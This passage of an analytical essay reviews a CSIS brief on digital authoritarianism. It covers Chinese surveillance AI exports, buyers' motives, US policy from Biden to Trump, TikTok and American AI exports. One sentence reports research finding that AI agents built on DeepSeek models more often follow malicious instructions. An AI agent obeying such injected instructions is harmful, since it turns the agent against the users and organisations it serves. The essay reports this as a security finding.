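The same economists then studied where the exports go. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), a fuller version of their January 2023 working paper of the same name, Beraja, Kao and colleagues gathered 1,636 deals made between 2008 and 2021 from company announcements and news reports. They compared these deals with trade in 16 categories of other advanced goods to separate surveillance AI from China's general strength as an exporter.

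China was the largest exporter of surveillance AI, with 250 deals to the United States' 215. Relative to its trade in the other goods, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such pattern. Three American companies, IBM, Microsoft and Google, had restricted such sales, but these restrictions don't explain the difference, since American exports leaned even more towards mature democracies before the first of them in 2018.

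Autocracies and weak democracies were roughly 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and unrest did not increase purchases from the United States. These estimates are only borderline statistically significant, but they fit the evidence from inside China.

It is much less clear whether the purchases then make a country more authoritarian. Election quality declined in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. One of 21 heavier buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 lighter buyers, but chance could easily produce a gap that size in so small a sample. Beraja and colleagues themselves suggest that a government's decision to tighten control may cause both the purchases and the decline.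 They found a similar but less certain decline among unfree countries that bought from the United States.

The study also found that China's deals were split almost evenly between mature democracies and all other countries, whereas Yayboke and Brannen describe sales to "like-minded regimes". China dominates the market less than early findings suggested. David Yang, one of the economists, said at an event transcribed in CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* that Chinese exporters accounted for half of the world's facial recognition deals. In the 2025 data on surveillance AI, their share is about 15 percent.

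Individual cases show how exports can help a government repress people, even if we can't tell from the statistics how often they do. Weber reports that in Zambia, Huawei engineers helped officials get into opposition politicians' phones after the officials had tried and failed. Meiya Pico, a Chinese digital forensics company, has trained police in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand.

These cases help Weber answer sceptics who think other countries can't adopt the Chinese system. Polyakova and Meserole had expected China's most advanced equipment to be too expensive for most governments. Weber replies that even very poor states such as Zimbabwe and Uganda have managed to pay for it, and that China helps with free trials, subsidised prices and state loans, and let Ecuador pay in oil. Other sceptics argue that the equipment is useless without as many police and informers as China has.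 Weber replies that many autocracies have large security forces of their own, and that a government doesn't need to match China to frighten people out of protesting.

That last point is persuasive. But it also means that the buyer's own police and politics determine much of the technology's effect. Chilukuri and Scanlon agree that the political effect of a facial recognition camera depends on the rules for its use, and free societies can limit what it collects and how long they keep the data.

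### Why governments buy

Research on the buyers of Chinese surveillance technology was available before the brief came out. In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (April 2020), Greitens identified both "push" factors from China and "pull" factors in the buying countries. Countries strategically important to China were more likely to adopt its systems, but so were countries with high crime rates. According to a later essay by Greitens, which the Asia Policy Program summarised in 2021, Chinese firms had exported surveillance platforms for policing and public safety to more than 80 countries by late 2019.

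Democracies also buy surveillance technology to fight crime. Brookings (2022) says the technology can reduce the burden on police and help them solve crimes, though it can also reinforce the biases it was supposed to remove. Mature democracies in the trade study signed more deals on average than other countries, about 18 compared with 8 or 9, probably because they are richer, but they bought less of the technology from China.

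Sales of Chinese surveillance tools can serve both the buyers' aims and China's strategy. The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) argues that governments buy the tools to meet local aims, while Beijing promotes them and uses that demand for its own purposes.

### Would an alternative reduce demand?

Yayboke and Brannen mainly want the United States to respond to Chinese exports by competing with them. They write that asking partners to reject Huawei or ZTE is "not a compelling enough strategy". They want the US government to invest in American and allied technology companies, then help them win foreign markets with development finance (public loans and investments for projects in poorer countries). They accept that this may require government intervention and congressional approval.

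For telecoms networks and data centres, later research supports Yayboke and Brannen. Chilukuri and Scanlon conducted more than 40 interviews and visited Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. They found that American warnings about data security often failed to persuade. Some officials told them, "We don't care about being listened to by the Chinese." Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying had damaged Washington's credibility, and many governments suspected that it only wanted to protect its own access to the world's data. If buyers don't care about the warnings, the price and quality of the alternative to Chinese technology matter more.

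Chilukuri and Scanlon also blame the West's failure in 4G and 5G on the lack of a competitor that could match Huawei's and ZTE's subsidised offers. The West's prospects are better in cloud computing and undersea cables. American companies hold 70 percent of the global cloud market, and American or allied companies built more than 90 percent of the world's cables.

Surveillance is different because, if China accounts for only 15 percent of deals, a government that wants to watch its citizens can buy from other countries. The trade study also found no link between receiving Chinese aid and buying Chinese surveillance AI, which casts some doubt on the idea that generous American finance would displace it. That test isn't decisive, because national aid totals could hide a loan tied to a single camera system, and Weber describes such deals.

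A city that mainly wants less crime might still choose an alternative. Chilukuri and Scanlon recommend that the United States promote "smart city" systems that respect people's rights, and some Chinese systems have disappointed their buyers, including those in Islamabad and Lahore. But a government facing mass protests wants to identify the protesters, and independent oversight and limits on data collection make a system less useful for that. The trade study found that such governments also buy more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, which suggests they want means of coercion in general.

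Yayboke and Brannen's recommendation on police demand offers no way to change what an insecure government wants. Export limits, court orders and local pressure for privacy laws would probably be more effective with such a government than offering it a cheaper network.

### The case for a harder line

Competition also does nothing about Chinese equipment already in place. The African Union case shows the risk, and Chilukuri and Scanlon report another case in Papua New Guinea, where a government data centre built by Huawei had serious security flaws that appeared deliberate. Even a government that does not mind Chinese spying can expose its allies' secrets or its own dissidents by using such equipment.

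Foreign sales also make Chinese companies stronger. Huawei earned nearly $50 billion abroad in 2024, about 41 percent of its revenue, and spent $25 billion on research and development. CloudWalk, a Chinese facial recognition company, got access to Zimbabwe's database of faces in return for building a national system there, and used the pictures to improve its algorithms. Restrictions could slow this cycle, and so could a competitor that won the contracts, if one exists.

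Even so, Chilukuri and Scanlon argue that trying to stop all Chinese technology would be undesirable and would fail, because China is the main trading partner of most of the world and many of its exports are harmless. They would concentrate on six areas, including undersea cables, data centres and AI, in the countries that matter most to American security. But they are tougher than Yayboke and Brannen in one respect, suggesting that countries seeking a special technology partnership with the United States might have to give up Chinese-linked infrastructure, a condition based on nationality.

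Remler makes the strongest case for such conditions. Remler argues that the greatest risks from Chinese AI come from China's political system, because no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the party's demands. Remler also cites evidence that AI agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Remler's six recommendations call for prompt risk assessments, security testing and more information sharing with allies, but not a general ban. These measures would help a government identify the specific threats that Yayboke and Brannen want it to act on.

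General norms are also easier to reconcile with restrictions based on a supplier's nationality than the brief implies. Governments could exclude from sensitive networks any supplier whose home government can secretly demand customers' data without independent review. This rule would exclude Huawei without naming any country. But buyers who remember Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance would ask whether American suppliers pass the same test, and the US government would need a convincing answer.

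AI models pose a newer problem for the strategy. At least seven Chinese developers now produce advanced models, and many are free to download. The 2017 law matters less when a foreign company runs such a model on its own computers, because the developer never sees the data. Remler worries instead about security weaknesses and party ideology inside the model. Development finance can make an allied mobile network cheaper than Huawei's, but it cannot undercut a free model, so an alternative would have to be free too and of similar quality.

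## How was the brief received, and what became of its proposals?

CSIS launched the brief with a webinar on 16 October 2020, the day after publication. Democracy Digest, a blog of the National Endowment for Democracy, ran a short notice that reproduced the brief's four challenges almost word for word and left out all 28 recommendations. Most later readers have also used the brief mainly for its description of the challenges rather than its recommendations.

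On 27 January 2021, a week after Joe Biden became president, Yayboke and Brannen tried to keep attention on policy by discussing on a CSIS podcast how their strategy fitted the new administration's priorities. The episode's listing, Metacast's *How Should President Biden Counter Digital Authoritarianism?* (2021), names Yayboke as both guest and stand-in host, so the discussion was not an outside test of their ideas.

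The brief drew more independent interest in March 2023 from The Looking Glass, the podcast of the SAIS Review of International Affairs, a Johns Hopkins journal. The episode notes on Goodpods, *Unpacking Digital Authoritarianism* (2023), praise the brief's "useful analytical set of concepts" but do not mention its recommendations.

Scholars have also taken up the brief's concepts. Pearson quotes its definition of digital authoritarianism to criticise it. Martina Lucaccini's 2024 working paper for Luiss, a university in Rome, uses a definition and a fourfold scheme that closely follow Yayboke and Brannen's. An online encyclopedia entry on digital authoritarianism cites them for the view that democracies also adopt its tools.

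Nobody seems to have published a sustained review of the recommendations, and no official document appears to cite the brief. This is unsurprising, since 28 unranked proposals addressed to a particular administration go out of date quickly and are harder to reuse than a one-sentence definition.

### Agreement or influence?

Several of the proposals became American policy after 2020, but that is poor evidence that the brief was the cause. Biden had already promised a summit of democracies and called on technology companies to stop their tools from serving surveillance states in a Foreign Affairs essay early in 2020, months before CSIS convened its experts.

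Staffing raises the same difficulty. Yayboke and Brannen wanted a senior National Security Council official to lead on digital authoritarianism, and in January 2021 Biden chose Shanthi Kalathil as the council's coordinator for democracy and human rights. Kalathil had co-written a 2003 book on how authoritarian governments handle the internet, so she did not need the brief to alert her to the problem. Brannen also joined the administration, but his job was at the Pentagon and dealt with military plans.

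Calls for an alternative to Chinese infrastructure were just as common in Washington. In January 2020, Senator Mark Warner and several colleagues proposed a federal fund for rivals to Huawei. In April 2023, the National Bureau of Asian Research's *Confronting the Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* urged Congress to offer other countries more competitive digital infrastructure, a proposal close to Yayboke and Brannen's.

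A better sign of influence would be the adoption of one of the brief's unusual proposals, such as a company-led coalition modelled on the counter-terrorism forum, but no such coalition followed. The brief may still have helped make familiar ideas respectable to both parties, though such an effect is very hard to detect.

### Democracy at home

In their recommendation on American democracy, Yayboke and Brannen asked political leaders to commit to peaceful transfers of power. Within three months, on 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol while Congress was confirming his defeat.

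Congress eventually responded with the Electoral Count Reform Act of December 2022, which states that the vice president has no power to reject electoral votes and requires a fifth of the members of each chamber to back an objection before Congress considers it. The act does not address online conspiracy theories, but it improves on the brief's appeal to leaders by limiting what they can do if they ignore such appeals.

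Feinstein's Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act, the brief's only specific proposal for placing legal limits on American campaigns, did worse. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2021, less than three months after Yayboke and Brannen endorsed it, and it had not become law when Feinstein died in 2023.

### Summits, declarations and an election

Biden's interim national security guidance of March 2021 made the defence of democracy a central aim of foreign policy. Biden issued it within the 100 days Yayboke and Brannen had allowed, but it was a statement of priorities, not the formal directive they had wanted.

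At the first Summit for Democracy, held online on 9 and 10 December 2021, the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, which aimed to keep surveillance technology away from governments that would misuse it. At the second summit, in March 2023, 25 governments, including that of the United States, backed a code of conduct, agreeing to consider human rights when they license exports of such technology.

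The code falls short of the brief because it is voluntary and doesn't require exporters to report how their products affect human rights. Bulgaria signed the code, but the exports to Azerbaijan that Human Rights Watch uncovered predate it, so they aren't evidence that it failed.

On 27 March 2023, Biden signed an executive order barring federal agencies from using commercial spyware that endangers American security or that foreign governments have used for repression. The order is the closest match to the brief's recommendation on demand for surveillance technology within democracies. It did not restrict purchases by state and local police or cover facial recognition.

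On 28 April 2022 the United States and about 60 partners issued the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, a non-binding commitment to keep the internet open and to respect rights online. Its principles closely resemble those in the brief. But India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa did not join at the launch, and large developing democracies like these are the most important countries to win over to an alternative to the Chinese model.

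Signing the declaration was also a poor guide to a country's infrastructure. Senegal signed, though in 2021 its president had endorsed a Chinese approach to data and the government had moved all its data to a centre that China funded. Lillian Nalwoga describes this in an essay in the Carnegie Endowment collection *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape* (Feldstein, 2025), and adds that outsiders do not know what access the Chinese authorities have to the data.

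The clearest success came at the International Telecommunication Union. Yayboke and Brannen had singled out the 2022 election for its secretary-general, a post then held by Houlin Zhao, a Chinese official. On 29 September 2022 the American candidate, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, beat Rashid Ismailov of Russia by 139 votes to 25.

The margin is weaker evidence about China than it might seem, because Zhao had served the maximum two terms and China had no candidate in the race. Russia's invasion of Ukraine seven months earlier probably also hurt Ismailov. Still, the United States campaigned for the post and won it, as Yayboke and Brannen had asked.

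### Money for an alternative

Yayboke and Brannen had suggested the 2021 Group of Seven meeting as a place to start on a more inclusive economic offer. At that meeting, the leaders launched Build Back Better World, an infrastructure plan for poorer countries. They relaunched it in 2022 as the Partnership for Global Infrastructure and Investment, aiming to raise $600 billion by 2027.

That figure mixes public money with private investment that governments hoped to attract, and it covers energy, health and transport as well as digital networks, so we cannot use it to work out how much new money went into alternatives to Huawei. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $1.5 billion specifically for the fund that Warner and colleagues had proposed, to develop wireless networks whose parts can come from different suppliers, so that a country could avoid depending on one company. This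 is the kind of industrial policy that Yayboke and Brannen thought would need Congress, but funding research does not by itself give countries such as Kenya a cheaper network to buy.

The Biden administration brought many of these strands together only in May 2024, when the State Department published a cyberspace and digital strategy built on "digital solidarity", the idea that countries that use technology in ways that respect rights should help one another become more secure and prosperous. Feldstein explains that the strategy was meant to bind countries together. Like the brief, it combines resilience at home with an offer to other countries. But Biden's term had only eight months left, and a strategy of this sort depends on the next administration wanting to continue it.

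### The change in 2025

The next administration took a different approach. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that the United States led the world in AI and intended to keep its lead. He warned that authoritarian governments use AI to "rewrite history, surveil users, and censor speech", a concern similar to the one in "Promote and Build". But he also promised to resist foreign regulation of American technology. Feldstein described the speech's approach as "starkly transactional", one in which countries that make concessions to Washington gain and the rest face punishment.

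Feldstein blames Trump only in part. China has subsidised its own technology companies and used trade to punish countries that defy it, and many other governments now put national control of technology ahead of common rules. A second Biden term would have met the same resistance, but under Trump the US government stopped arguing against the trend.

The largest practical loss for the proposals was the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which stopped running foreign aid on 1 July 2025. The State Department took over the programmes that survived. Yayboke and Brannen had relied on USAID's existing programmes and on its field staff, whom they wanted to train to spot digital repression. In 2024 the agency had adopted a digital policy intended to last until 2034.

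Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that USAID had achieved little since the Cold War despite heavy spending, and that aid should serve American interests and be run by the diplomats responsible for them. Critics replied that the cuts would cause deaths, that a president could not lawfully abolish an agency established by Congress, and that China would gain influence where the United States withdrew.

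Rubio's complaint about results has some merit in this field. In the Carnegie collection, Jonathan Corpus Ong and Dean Jackson write that funders of work against disinformation often want different things from the activists they pay, which leads to "ineffective and extractive workflows". They propose broader coalitions and more local control over projects, whereas closing the agency removed a funder without giving local groups any more say.

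### Foreign influence campaigns

The administration also ended much of the government's work against foreign influence campaigns. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, citing more urgent priorities and the risk of abuse. In April Rubio closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation and accused its predecessor of helping to silence Americans.

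Closing the offices was close to the opposite of what Yayboke and Brannen had advised, since they wanted companies to send intelligence agencies more reports about such campaigns. But their proposal had not addressed the administration's worry about speech. The closures protected Americans from misuse of those particular channels, but also left election officials with less help against real operations from Moscow or Beijing. Stricter rules on what the offices could collect might have guarded against misuse without reducing that help.

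Such rules would be hard to write, because foreign and domestic campaigns overlap. Janjira Sombatpoonsiri, another contributor to Feldstein's collection, studied foreign influence operations in Southeast Asia and found that local people join them for money, for an advantage in domestic power struggles, or because anti-Western messages appeal to them.

### Leaving the Freedom Online Coalition

Yayboke and Brannen had also recommended supporting the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that coordinates diplomacy on internet freedom. The United States helped found it in 2011 and chaired it in 2023. On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, including the coalition.

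The administration described the 66 as wasteful, redundant or hostile to American interests. One can make that case against the coalition, which issues statements and cannot compel its members to act, but membership required little and gave Washington a ready group of partners when a government shut down the internet or jailed bloggers. The coalition continues without the United States, which was its most powerful member.

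American policy did not reverse on every point. The AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025 calls for resisting Chinese influence in international bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union. Yayboke and Brannen would agree with that. But the plan also criticizes these bodies for promoting burdensome regulation, which fits poorly with the common norms on AI and human rights that Yayboke and Brannen wanted.

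### TikTok

Yayboke and Brannen had advised against singling out companies or nationalities for bans, but both parties later did so. In April 2024 Congress passed, and Biden signed, a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The law names both companies, and its wider rules apply to apps controlled from a short list of "foreign adversary" countries.

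The brief left open what counts as a specific security threat. The Supreme Court gave a kind of answer in January 2025, when it upheld the law because Beijing could obtain data on Americans, without requiring proof that it had done so. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement, until a deal in January 2026 moved the American business into a new company in which ByteDance kept just under a fifth of the shares. A government looking for an excuse to control a foreign platform could cite this forced restructuring as easily as a ban.

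### Exporting American AI

The proposal to build an alternative survived the change of government better than the others, though for different reasons. On 23 July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting American AI. Groups of companies propose complete packages, from chips and data systems to models and applications, and the government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy, loans, guarantees and other finance.

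The method is close to the one Yayboke and Brannen recommended, and the administration shares their view that countries will buy Chinese technology if nobody offers them an alternative. Its stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and reduce dependence on adversaries' systems. The order requires exporters to follow existing export controls but adds no separate human rights test for buyers.

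Governments that buy mainly on price may not mind the missing test. It matters more to the people they govern, because a package that includes cameras and AI software could help police watch dissidents whether the supplier was Chinese or American.

Some governments may also hesitate to swap one dependence for another. Arindrajit Basu argues in the Carnegie collection that an administration competing with China in developing countries should choose initiatives that "resonate internationally" as well as serve American interests. His argument is a practical reason to follow the brief's principles, even for an administration that does not value them for their own sake.

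Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, gives some idea of what an American alternative looks like when provided commercially. According to Nalwoga, by May 2025 it was operating legally in 18 African countries and reportedly cost less than the leading internet provider in at least five of them. Kenya dropped a rule requiring 30 percent local ownership of foreign technology companies in August 2023, the month after Starlink launched there. Many people believed the government did this for Starlink's benefit, which suggests that a good product can win over a government without warnings about Chinese equipment.

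Nalwoga thinks Starlink may be preferable to Chinese systems, but sees some of the same dangers in it. SpaceX has built spy satellites for an American intelligence agency, so African governments have reason to ask who can see their citizens' data. In May 2024, Zimbabwe's regulator gave sole distribution of Starlink to a company whose owner has close ties to the presidency. Nalwoga worries that officials could use that connection to authorise surveillance of the opposition. This is a risk rather than a documented abuse, but human rights conditions on American exports would be meant to prevent such risks.
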